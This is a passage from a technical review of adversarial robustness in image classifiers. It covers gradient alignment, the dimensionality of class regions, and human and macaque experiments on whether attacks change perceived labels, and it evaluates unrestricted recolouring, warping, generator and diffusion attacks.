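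To test this, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with three methods (adversarial training, randomized smoothing and a penalty on the gradient), each at many strengths. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and measured how much the classifiers' outputs changed under noise along the surface and off it. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-surface noise. As the training got stronger, sensitivity to off-surface noise fell steadily, while sensitivity to noise along the surface stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. All three methods gave this pattern, as the argument predicts.

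To measure alignment, they used a diffusion model to get the direction that makes an image more typical of its class, then compared each classifier's gradient with that direction using a standard measure of visual similarity. The similarity rose with the strength of robust training up to an intermediate level, then declined. In another test, they added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a known distractor. Even a standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

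I would call this good evidence for a link between off-surface robustness and alignment, with two gaps.

Srinivas and colleagues did not prove that robust training must lead to off-surface robustness, and they used a computed measure of similarity in place of human judgement. The surface also has limits as an explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) cite several studies that found adversarial examples on the surface itself, so an attack can stay among natural-looking images and fool a model without changing what people see.

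### Whether aligned gradients make a model robust

If robust training produces aligned gradients, training for aligned gradients might produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tried it. They added a term to the ordinary loss that compares the gradient of each class score $g_k$ with a target direction $v_k$ that leads towards class $k$:

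$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_{k} \Big( 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x g_k(x),\, v_k(x)\big) \Big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The network trains only on unaltered images. Ganz and colleagues used simple target directions, such as the difference between the average image of class $k$ and the current image, and also directions computed from a diffusion model. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of one type of network, in percent, with AutoAttack as the attack.

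| Training | Unaltered images | L2 attack, 0.5 | L-infinity attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Aligned to class averages | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Aligned to a diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

The rise from 0% to 55% came without training on any attacked images. Raising $\lambda$ made the gradients look more aligned and the networks more robust. Under an L2 attack of size 1, twice the usual budget, the network aligned to a diffusion model kept 30.4% accuracy, while the L2 adversarially trained network kept 18.8%.

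But the experiment does not show that alignment itself causes the robustness. Training a network to match a given set of directions may also make its gradient change less from one image to the next, and that alone could help against attacks. Ganz and colleagues also judged alignment by eye, without a numerical measure. The results are also weaker for L-infinity attacks. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, the simple target directions gave about 14–15% accuracy under the L2 attack but at most 0.2% under the L-infinity attack. So training towards images of the target class is not enough for robustness to every kind of attack.

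*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) offers some theoretical support. It uses the distance between an image and the boundary where the classifier's answer changes to argue that certain classifiers with aligned gradients are robust. However, it defines alignment geometrically, without human judgement. On present evidence, training for alignment can produce substantial L2 robustness, but whether the alignment itself causes that robustness is still open.

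### The set of images that a model assigns to a class

An attack that starts from a photograph explores only the images near it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, defined as every possible image to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with random static and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9, with no limit on how far the image may move.

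They then measure how many dimensions the samples fill, mainly with the participation ratio:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, $d$ is 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction.

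For a standard, non-robust CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy, $d$ was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural photographs of a class, it was about 10. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently assigns vastly more images to "cat" than people would. This mismatch is called "exponential misalignment". Across 18 networks, $d$ fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust network. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, where $d$ was more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard network and about 20 for photographs.

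Salvatore and colleagues propose that this is why adversarial examples exist. If the set for "cat" fills nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog is close to some picture that the network calls a cat. They support this with a simplified model in which the set is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in a $D$-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the set then contains the term $(D-d)/6$, which is 2 when $D$ is 3,072 and $d$ is 3,060. In the real networks, the distance from random static to the set also grew as $d$ fell.

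The correlation is convincing, but the explanation needs more support. In the simplified model, the distance term is 470 when $d$ is 250 and 510 when $d$ is 10. A network that reaches 250 already has almost all of the gain in distance, so its remaining excess dimensions do little to explain why the best networks still fail so often. The study also didn't reduce $d$ directly to see whether robustness followed. The comparison with people is uneven too, because it uses natural photographs to represent what people recognise as cats. People would confidently recognise many other pictures as cats, including photographs of cats with some static added.

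### Where alignment is partial

Most of the samples look like noise, even for networks with substantial robustness. One network with 43% robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable for any class, and its $d$ ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, the classes with its lowest values of $d$ (140, 133 and 80), but its samples for the other classes did not resemble those classes. On the same model, an attack towards "deer" may therefore draw a deer while an attack towards another class adds only noise.

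This seems to conflict with the pictures that Tsipras and colleagues produced, since their networks were no more robust than these. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting images. Tsipras and colleagues began with photographs, and Santurkar and colleagues with blurry patches in the colours of the class. Salvatore and colleagues began with static, which is far from anything in the training data, and stopped as soon as the network was confident. Robustness tests start from photographs, so the earlier pictures better indicate what an attack in such a test will draw.

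The strength of robust training also matters. Kaur and colleagues varied the noise in randomized smoothing and found that the attack tended to draw a single coherent object when there was a lot of noise, but scattered features of the class across the picture when there was little. Even the better pictures could lack overall coherence. In one, a solar dish was made of several overlapping dishes. Stronger training does not always help, since Srinivas and colleagues found the decline at high strengths. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that alignment rose with robustness on ImageNet but seemed to level off on MNIST.

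Finally, an attack on a robust model can only draw features that the model has learned to use. Santurkar and colleagues trained an L-infinity-robust network to tell horses from zebras, and it appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. Attacks that pushed this network from "zebra" to "horse" did not produce a plausible horse. If an attack changes the sky but not the stripes, people still see a zebra, so the answer "horse" is an ordinary error.

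## Experiments on whether people see the new class

The researchers in the last section judged their own pictures. Finding out what other people see requires showing them attacked images without revealing the attack's aim and recording their answers. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) did this with ImageNet photographs in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They use "wormhole" to mean a small change to an image that makes people see a very different class.

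### Nine animals and four guide models

Gaziv and colleagues made the attacks by following the gradient of a guide model, without using any human answers. They compared four guide models, all versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The photographs showed nine kinds of animal: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. For each photograph, they ran an untargeted attack and eight targeted ones, one towards each of the other classes, at budgets from 0.1 to 50.

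They then recruited 119 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a blank grey screen, then nine labelled buttons. The participant had to press one of the buttons but had no time limit.

Some participants don't pay attention on every trial. To correct for this, each session included ten very easy trials with a blue circle or triangle. If a participant answers at random on a share $\gamma$ of trials, and would otherwise choose some class with probability $p$, then the measured rate is

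$$p' = (1-\gamma)\,p + \frac{\gamma}{9}$$

The easy trials give an estimate of $\gamma$, and solving for $p$ then gives the corrected rate. For a participant with $\gamma = 0.09$, a measured rate of 55% becomes 59%. The average $\gamma$ was 4.9%, so the correction changes the results little.

With the guide trained at 3, an untargeted attack with a budget of 30 moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original class. An attack with the same budget on the standard guide had almost no effect, so the size of the change can't explain the difference. Random noise of that size also had little effect. People gave a wrong answer for 13.4% of images with random noise and 11.6% of unaltered ones, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

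Targeted attacks at the same budget led people to choose the intended class about 60% of the time. On unaltered images, they would choose it about 1.5% of the time, assuming their 11.6% of errors are spread evenly over the eight wrong classes. This is a better baseline than the 11% expected from random choice, because people don't choose at random when the photograph is clear. Attacks on the standard guide did not move people towards the target, and neither did blending the photograph with one of the target class up to the same budget.

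The guide trained at 10 was somewhat less effective than the one trained at 3, and the guide trained at 1 was much less effective. Gaziv and colleagues also tried guides with L-infinity training, which matches the common CIFAR-10 benchmark, and report significantly weaker targeted effects. The strong results therefore came from a particular kind of robust model.

### What a budget of 30 allows

Each image has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values, which makes 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, a budget of 30 changes each number by

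$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077 \approx \frac{20}{255}$$

This is ten times the guide's training budget of 3, and people can see it. It is still small compared with the typical distance between photographs, about 130.

An L2 budget need not be spread evenly over the pixels, though. Squared distance adds up over pixels, and $30^2$ is about 5% of $130^2$, so the budget would also allow replacing about that share of a typical photograph, a square of roughly 50 by 50 pixels, with a piece of another one. A small bird would fit in that square. This makes it less surprising that changes of this size can alter what people see. It is more interesting that following a classifier's gradient produces such changes from almost any starting photograph.

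At smaller budgets the effect shrinks quickly. With the best guide, the share of people choosing the target first passed 10% at a budget of about 9. At 3, a typical L2 budget for attacks on ImageNet models, it was therefore below 10%. The experiment is strong evidence about large attacks on robust models, and it gives little reason to think that ordinary ImageNet tests are full of relabelled images. (CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, and the estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that some change their label even at the standard budget.)

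### People need about twice the change

Gaziv and colleagues also tested whether perturbations change people's answers as easily as they change those of robust models. They compared people with a surrogate, a second network with the same design and training as the guide but different random initial weights. Comparing people with the guide would have been unfair, because the attack used the guide's gradient and a person's gradient can't be computed. To change the same share of answers, the perturbation had to be about twice as large for people as for the surrogate.

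Suppose that half of the surrogate's answers change at a budget of 8. Half of people's answers would then change at about 16. At a budget of 12, the network would have changed its answer on many images where people had not, and these are ordinary errors. At 30, most people would have changed their answers too, so the original label would no longer be a good standard.

This factor compares how often people's and the surrogate's answers leave the original class, but doesn't check whether they move to the same new class. If people now see a bird and the network answers "frog", both count as disrupted, but the network is still wrong. The factor also depends on the guide. An attack that follows a network's gradient will miss some of the changes people are most sensitive to, so a guide closer to human vision might change people's answers with a smaller budget. Gaziv and colleagues therefore describe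 their estimates of human sensitivity as lower bounds.

### Earlier attacks that used standard models

Before this experiment, the evidence suggested that attacks could influence people's answers but not reverse them. In the brief-display study described earlier, Elsayed and colleagues had 38 people choose between two classes (cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage). They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurs the image away from the centre, as the eye does, and then attacked all ten at once. As a control, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, so that it kept its size and texture but no longer lined up with the picture.

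People made more mistakes with the attack than with the control, though not everyone did. Accuracy was lower with the attack for 22 of 35 people in the cat-and-dog sessions and 16 of 24 in the spider-and-snake sessions. In another test, neither available answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the class the attack had targeted more often than chance, which is hard to explain by loss of image quality alone.

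Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report the size of the first effect in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, apparently from the same data, since the design and the numbers of participants match. The attack raised the error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points over the control. When 50 other people sorted cats from dogs without a time limit, the error rates were 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that part of this increase could come from the perturbation covering important parts of the animal.

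Their main experiments used small changes and no time limit. People saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, such as an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck", and chose the one that looked more like a cat. On other trials they chose the one that looked more like a truck, which checked that they were not just picking the more distorted picture. When colour values were changed by at most 2 steps out of 255, 52% of people's choices were the version altered towards the class they were asked for. A network that was not used to make the images chose that version 85.3% of the time.

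With almost 400 participants, a preference of 52% is a real effect, but it falls far short of showing that the label changed. People can find one omelette very slightly more cat-like than another and still see both as omelettes. When they had to classify a single attacked image, they made few mistakes, even with changes of up to 16 steps.

### Why the robust guide makes such a difference

Smaller changes do not explain why the earlier attacks were weaker. Elsayed and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32 steps, whereas the later experiment's budget of 30 comes to about 20 steps per value when spread evenly. The cleanest comparison is within the later experiment, where the standard and robust guides were tested with the same photographs, budget and task.

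This fits the toy model with one visible feature and 10,000 faint ones. An attack on the standard guide can change faint features that people hardly notice, but an attack on the robust guide has to change something like the outline of a head, which people also use to recognize the class.

Attacking many standard networks at once may be a weaker way to get the same result, because the attack has to find features that all of them share. Elsayed and colleagues attacked a picture of a cat that already looked a little like a dog, and the result looked more and more like a dog as they increased the number of networks from one to ten. The type of network also matters. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which builds up an image from small local patterns, with one based on self-attention, which compares distant parts of the image directly. The two networks were almost equally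 accurate, but the self-attention network's perturbations followed edges in the photograph more closely, and people more often judged its images to be closer to the target class.

### Guessing among nine buttons

The untargeted result of 90% doesn't by itself show that people saw a new class, because the attack could instead have made the photographs unrecognisable. People had to press one of nine buttons whatever they saw, and if they had guessed evenly, 8/9 of their answers, or 89%, would have differed from the original class. A "none of these" button would have separated images that people saw as a new class from images they couldn't label.

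The targeted result is much better evidence, because random guesses hit the target only one time in nine. If a share $q$ of the answers came from people who saw the target, and all the others were even guesses, then

$$q + \frac{1-q}{9} = 0.60, \quad \text{so} \quad q = 0.55$$

Blind guessing therefore explains only about five of the sixty points. Educated guessing is harder to rule out. Someone who sees a greenish blur and has to choose among nine animals may well press "frog" without seeing a frog. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that such guessing had inflated earlier reports of agreement between people and networks. With controls for the choice of images and answer options, among other things, agreement fell to near chance.

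In a follow-up test, Gaziv and colleagues repeated the targeted attacks from other starting points, always with a budget of 30. People chose the target 51% of the time for photographs of the same animals from a different source, 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% for images that started as random noise. Yet Gaziv and colleagues note that attacks from noise often failed to produce convincing pictures of some classes. Noise contains no original animal to suggest a different answer, so a few features resembling the target may be enough to decide which button people press. The 60% for photographs is probably also higher than the share of people who would have named the target without a list.

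However, the small number of classes also makes the test much harder. The "dog" class combines 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so an attack that turned a beagle into a basset hound would not have counted as a change. It had to get people from "dog" to a different class, such as "crab". People also tended to choose the intended class, although less often, when the attack aimed at the average features of 60 photographs of a class outside the original nine, such as koala, octopus or zebra.

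The results also don't show how many images have a new label. The 60% is an average over answers, and an image needed answers from only two people to enter the analysis. Everyone could have seen the target in 60% of the images and nobody in the rest, or 60% of people could have seen it in each image. A plurality vote would relabel 60% of the images in the first case and all of them in the second. A rule that requires 70% agreement would relabel 60% in the first case and none in the second. Some images may also need two labels. In another test, Gaziv and colleagues used the guide to target a frog and a bird at once, and people could often recognise both in the resulting image.

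### Whether people simply looked too briefly

People might recover the original class if they saw the image for longer than 200 milliseconds. The supplement reports a test with display times of up to 800 milliseconds, in which the share of changed answers stayed about the same. So the effect does not come from the 200-millisecond limit, unlike the effect found by Elsayed and colleagues, whose images generally did not fool people with unlimited time. No flickering pattern followed the image, so people could also keep processing what they had seen.

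The test used a budget of 20 instead of 30 and showed pictures for at most 800 milliseconds. A true label calls for unhurried answers, which this experiment didn't collect. Someone with unlimited time might notice the remains of a dog's ear under the bird's feathers. The results stayed flat up to 800 milliseconds, so a complete reversal with longer viewing is unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible.

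### Making the correct class easier to see

If a robust model's gradient contains features that people use, following it towards the *correct* class should help people recognize the image. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the original experiment, tested this by showing 62 people photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. Accuracy was 75% on unaltered photographs and 84% after a robust ResNet-50's gradient was used, with a budget of 20, to strengthen the correct class. Ordinary tools that adjust contrast and lighting had no significant effect, though they changed the pixels more.

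Talbot and colleagues then used the method for teaching. Beginners learned to tell apart four kinds of moth or four kinds of skin lesion, with feedback after each answer. One group trained on enhanced images, with a budget that started at 8 and halved after each block of trials until it reached zero. The final test used only unaltered images, and guessing would have given 25% accuracy.

| Training images | Moths, test accuracy | Skin lesions, test accuracy |
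|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, random selection | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, random selection | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, easy images first | 60% | 47% |

This answers part of the objection about guessing. Learning to respond to artefacts in the enhanced images would not help people classify unaltered ones, so the enhancement must have drawn their attention to features that real moths and lesions have. The benefit also depended on the order of the images. When Talbot and colleagues shuffled the enhanced images, so that the strongest changes no longer came first, the benefit shrank to 53% for moths and was no longer significant for skin lesions.

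The robust model's score for the correct class, before conversion to a probability, also predicted fairly well how hard people found an unaltered photograph. People were more likely to classify a photograph correctly when the score was higher. This suggests that an attack on a robust model is most likely to change people's answers on photographs they already find hard, although Talbot and colleagues did not test that.

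### Steering neurons in monkeys

Recordings from the brain avoid the problem of answer buttons. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 as models of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects and faces. The researchers recorded the neurons' responses to 800 photographs and fitted each network to predict them. The two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

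They then used each network to alter ten photographs in steps meant to raise or lower a neural site's activity by set amounts, and showed the results to the monkey the next day. The correlation between intended and recorded activity was 0.855 with the robust network and 0.470 with the standard one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. Judged by eye, the robust network's changes emphasised the contours of faces, while the standard network's changes emphasised textures such as hair and fur.

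Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports the same pattern in a larger study of five macaques and ten networks. Adversarially trained networks of two different designs steered neurons most reliably, and their changes again looked more like shapes than textures. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* adds that the networks that fail tend to make very fine-grained changes, to which the neurons respond less. Some of these networks can still predict which images made by *other* networks will steer the neurons. Predicting the response to a given image is evidently easier than finding a change that produces that response, and an attack depends on finding such a change.

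The changes can also be quite precise. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to shift the activity of about ten neural sites in a chosen pattern without otherwise disturbing it. At one site, ordinary photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, while versions with almost invisible changes averaged 514. Across four experiments in three monkeys, the typical shift in the intended direction was 2.7 times the normal variation in activity from image to image, and about two and a half times the unintended shift. The model consistently predicted larger effects than the monkeys' neurons showed, much as the surrogate in the human experiment was easier to influence than people were.

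These recordings don't show what the monkeys took the pictures to be, and a neuron can fire more strongly without any change of label. They support shared features as an explanation of the human results more than they support the results themselves. That explanation is also limited. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, point out that a change that works on a model can also work on people when the two match only partly, and that on images built to make robust models disagree, each model agreed with people at about chance.

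## Label changes under attacks not limited by pixel distance

The attacks in the labelling experiments above all limited how much pixel values could change. An unrestricted attack has no such limit, so it needs another constraint to keep the true label the same. This may be a rule about which colours look natural, or a generative model that is supposed to generate only cats when the attacker requests a cat.

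Most of these attacks are less unrestricted than the name suggests. They still search for changes that raise the classifier's loss, but they search over the settings of some procedure that alters the picture, instead of over the pixels. Kang and colleagues write the attacked image as

$$x' = A(x, \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

where $A$ is the procedure and $\delta$ its settings. A budget of 0.1 may be negligible for one procedure and enough to redraw the whole picture for another. The number therefore gives no information about labels until someone looks at the images it allows.

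### Recolouring

The simplest recolouring attack is SemanticAdv. It shifts each pixel's hue and saturation but leaves its value, the largest of its red, green and blue levels, unchanged. The version that Fazlija and colleagues tested makes up to 1,000 attempts per picture. Fixing the value keeps much of the pattern of light and dark, although colours with the same value, such as pure yellow and pure blue, can differ in how bright they look. It is still a fairly good safeguard against changing the true label, because people can recognise most objects in a black-and-white photograph.

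Two later attacks recolour regions separately. cAdv manipulates the colour hints given to an existing network that adds colour to pictures. Natural Color Fool (NCF) divides the photograph into segments and recolours each one with colours that the same kind of thing has in a large collection of real scenes.

Recolouring can still change the label when colour helps define the class. ImageNet has several lizard classes, including "green lizard", and Fazlija and colleagues show a photograph from this class that NCF turned a vivid, unrealistic red. Most people would still call it a lizard, but some might well pick a different class if they had to choose among ImageNet's lizards. Whether an edit changes the label can therefore depend on how many similar classes there are to choose from.

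The safeguard is harder to maintain when the attacked model is robust. When Fazlija and colleagues used NCF and cAdv on a robust model, the resulting colours were more conspicuous than in the papers that introduced these attacks. They suggest that the earlier papers may have picked flattering examples, or that the robust model may have resisted subtle recolouring. They did not run the same attacks on an ordinary model, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

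### Warping, weather and overlays

A warping attack moves the contents of a picture around. In Elastic, the version Kang and colleagues use, the new colour at position $(i,j)$ is the original colour at position $(i,j) + V(i,j)$, and the attack optimises the displacements $V$. With no limit on $V$, every pixel could copy its colour from anywhere in the photograph, so the attack could assemble almost any picture from the available colours. Elastic prevents this by capping the displacements and blurring them. The blur forces neighbouring pixels to move together, so the attack can stretch a dog's ear but cannot scatter its pixels.

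Weather effects, such as the fog and snow attacks described earlier, and overlays cover the picture instead. Among the overlays, Gabor adds striped noise, Wood adds rings like those in timber, and Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons. Pixel replaces blocks of the image with their average colour. At high strength, these attacks are more likely to make an image impossible to label than to give it a new label, because hiding a dog behind thick fog, for example, doesn't make it look like a cat.

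ImageNet-UA, a 2019 benchmark built from such attacks, uses a range of strengths for each one. To choose them, Kang and colleagues trained networks against each attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, doubling the strength from one network to the next. The minimum strength was the highest at which a network trained against the attack still came within 3 percentage points of the 87% accuracy that an ordinary network gets on unaltered images. The maximum was the lowest strength that either reduced the trained network's accuracy below 25% or produced images that confused people. For the Gabor attack, this gave ten strengths, from 6.25 to 3,200. They then kept the six at which the trained networks' accuracies best matched those under an L-infinity attack.

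The accuracy floor is only a weak guarantee that images keep their true label. It measures what a network can still recognise, and a network trained on foggy images may learn to identify a dog from traces that people can't see. The second criterion covers this case, but the rule doesn't specify how many people must be confused, or by how many images. A floor of 25% also allows the network to misclassify three quarters of the images at the strongest setting, without showing how many of those people could still recognise.

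The way Kang and colleagues computed the score partly makes up for this. They divided a model's accuracy, summed over the six strengths, by the accuracy of networks trained against that very attack:

$$\text{UAR} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of the tested model at } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy after training on the attack, at } \varepsilon_k}$$

Suppose that fog makes 40% of the images unreadable at every strength, that the fog-trained network gets 60% right, and that the tested model gets 30% right. The tested model's accuracy is 30%, but its score is 50 because the unreadable images lower both sums. The correction is rough because trained networks also make mistakes on readable images.

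The 2023 version of the paper, whose first author is Maximilian Kaufmann, dropped this division. Kang and colleagues used nineteen attacks, each at a low, medium and high strength, and scored models by their plain average accuracy over eight of them. Under this score, every unreadable image counts as a full error unless the model guesses the original label. They therefore ran a human study to make sure that medium-strength attacks preserve what the images show, and they report their main results at that strength. The study's stated aim did not cover the high strength.

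At medium strength, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 1.6%. Adversarial training raised this to 10.0% with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and to 13.9% with an L2 budget of 5. DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabeled images, did best at 27.7%.

These failure rates are so high that the conclusion would hold even if a moderate number of images had lost their true labels. If 20% of the attacked images were unreadable and the L2-trained network got all of them wrong, it would still have failed on about 83% of the rest. There is also some evidence that the images kept their content. Under Kaleidoscope, the L2-trained ResNet-50 got 0.3% right and DINOv2 got 46.2%. The comparison is imperfect because the attack makes different images for each model, but polygons of this strength evidently leave enough of many photographs visible to identify the class.

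### Searching the inputs of an image generator

A generator removes the need for a starting photograph. The one that Song and colleagues used takes a requested class $s$ and a list of random numbers $z$, and draws a picture $x' = g(z, s)$. The attack keeps the request fixed, say at "3", and adjusts $z$ until the classifier gives a different answer $t$. It minimises

$$-\log p_f(t \mid x') \;-\; \lambda_2 \log p_c(s \mid x') \;+\; \lambda_1 \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\ 0\big)$$

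Here $p_f$ is the probability from the classifier under attack, and the first term pushes that classifier towards the wrong answer. To preserve the true label, the second term favours images that a separate classifier, $p_c$, trained alongside the generator, still classifies as a 3. The third term keeps the $m$ numbers in $z$ close to a random starting point $z^0$, mainly so that the attack doesn't produce the same image every time.

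Both protections can fail. The generator sometimes produces a bad 3, and the search can find pictures that fool the second classifier as well as the first. Song and colleagues therefore had crowd workers decide whether each picture showed the requested class.

Of the classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked, two MNIST networks had mathematical proofs of robustness to small pixel changes, and the rest had adversarial training. The table gives the share of pictures that a majority of workers put in the requested class. These pictures were made without the optional pixel noise that the team also tried.

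| Classifier under attack | Pictures | Requested class confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| First network with a proof | MNIST digits | 86.6% |
| Second network with a proof | MNIST digits | 88.8% |
| Adversarially trained | MNIST digits | 85.2% |
| Adversarially trained | House numbers | 84.2% |
| Adversarially trained | Faces, male or female | 91.1% |

So for roughly 9% to 16% of the pictures, the classifier's disagreement with the requested label was not a confirmed error. The confirmation rate varied widely between digits. For the two networks with proofs, workers confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3% of the pictures that should have shown a 1, compared with at least 80% for every other digit. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so there may be few ways to vary it without producing another digit or no digit at all. The generator may also have caused some of the failures, since it can draw a poor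 digit even without an attack.

Song and colleagues chose digits and faces partly because workers would find them less ambiguous than CIFAR-10 photographs. Label failures could therefore be more common on images that are harder to label.

Workers were also shown a generated picture next to a real one and asked which was synthetic. They were right 76.8% of the time for pictures made against the first network with a proof and 78.2% for the second, where guessing would give 50%. Most of these pictures still kept their intended label, so a picture can look artificial without changing the label people give it.

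### A figure of 99.2%, and the models behind it

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) reported a higher figure in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Their attack uses StyleGAN, an image generator with two groups of inputs. The style variables control large features, such as a bedroom's camera angle, furniture and colours, and the noise variables control small details. The attack changes either group in fixed steps in the direction that misleads the classifier, and stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer.

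The attack relies on the generator to produce realistic images and on early stopping to keep the result close to the starting image. It has no second classifier to keep the label from changing.

Poursaeed and colleagues had three workers label each of 4,800 attacked pictures from the LSUN image collection, 400 for each of twelve classes (ten kinds of scene, plus cats and cars). The majority vote matched the intended class for 99.2% of the pictures. The match rate was 99.7% when the attack changed the noise variables and 98.7% when it changed the style variables, which made a few pictures unrecognisable.

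The classifiers, however, were Inception-v3 networks without adversarial training. An untargeted attack needed only 3.7 steps on average with the noise variables and 6.8 with the style variables. Each step moved a style variable by 0.004, so seven steps could move it by at most 0.028. If a robust network took 100 steps to fool, the same variable could move by up to 0.4, and the method would not guarantee that a bedroom still looked like a bedroom.

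The direction of the search also matters, because the gradient of a robust model often contains features that people recognise, and a good generator can draw them convincingly. Following that gradient through the generator could turn an image of a kitchen into a plausible dining room, in which case the classifier's new label would be correct.

The face images already show something like this. Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a network that classifies faces as male or female, and the attack sometimes removed a man's beard or made a woman's face look more masculine. Workers did not label the faces, so the 99.2% figure doesn't cover the task where a label change seems most likely.

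When Poursaeed and colleagues trained networks on attacked pictures, they left out those that had taken ten or more search steps, to avoid unrealistic images. This training raised accuracy on attacked scenes from 0% to 78.4%, but they did not report human labels for attacks on the resulting network.

They tested one robust classifier, an ImageNet network with randomized smoothing. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% on unaltered images to 37.8% on noise-based attacks and 21.7% on style-based ones. It isn't clear whether they aimed the attack at this network or reused pictures made against another. If they reused pictures, those pictures probably kept their true labels, because the search that produced them had stopped early. The results of Song and colleagues are better evidence about attacks aimed at robust models. But the two studies used different generators and pictures, so the gap between 99%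 and about 87% can't all be due to robustness.

### Editing photographs with diffusion models

Diffusion models produce a picture by starting from noise and removing it in steps. They can redraw a photograph in far more detail than older generators. Fazlija and colleagues tested three diffusion attacks, which use different methods to preserve the image's true label.

DiffAttack optimises the compressed version of the photograph that the diffusion model works on. It penalises changes to the model's attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to each other and to words describing it. Preserving the layout and the link to the word "lizard" should preserve the lizard, but the model's link between a picture and a word need not match what people see.

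ACA also searches in the compressed space. It takes ten steps and limits the total change there to 0.1. It relies on the diffusion model to decode any nearby point into a natural-looking picture, but that picture can show something different from the original.

AdvPP treats the attack as drawing a random picture from a distribution with two factors:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x') \;\propto\; p_{\text{victim}}(x') \cdot p_{\text{distance}}(x' \mid x)$$

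The first factor is large when the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants. The second is large when the image keeps the meaning of the original, as measured by a generative model trained for that purpose.

Because the factors multiply, a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. Suppose that one candidate picture keeps the original's meaning (0.9) but barely affects the classifier (0.01), while another has lost much of the meaning (0.1) but misleads the classifier well (0.5). The products are 0.009 and 0.05, so the attack favours the second by more than five to one. With an ordinary classifier, there may be a third candidate that scores 0.9 and 0.5, which the attack will favour over both. With a robust classifier, there are fewer such pictures, and the attack then either fails or produces a picture that has lost some of the original's meaning.

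### Six attacks on a robust ImageNet model

Fazlija and colleagues ran three recolouring and three diffusion attacks against the same ResNet-50, adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs, up to three per class, that the network classified correctly with high confidence. Each showed exactly one ImageNet object and had no visible edits. These photographs are among the easiest in the collection, so their labels should be harder to change than those of typical images.

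Of the 599 people invited through Prolific, an online recruitment service, 346 completed the study and passed its checks, which included tests for colour blindness and for understanding of the task. Each participant rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 images from one of the attacks on the scale described earlier, from −2 for modified to +2 for real. The attacked images were all ones on which the attack had succeeded.

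The last column of the table gives the accuracy of four ordinary networks that the attacks did not target, measured on the same attacked images. All four were about 99% accurate on the original photographs.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, unaltered | Accuracy of four other networks |
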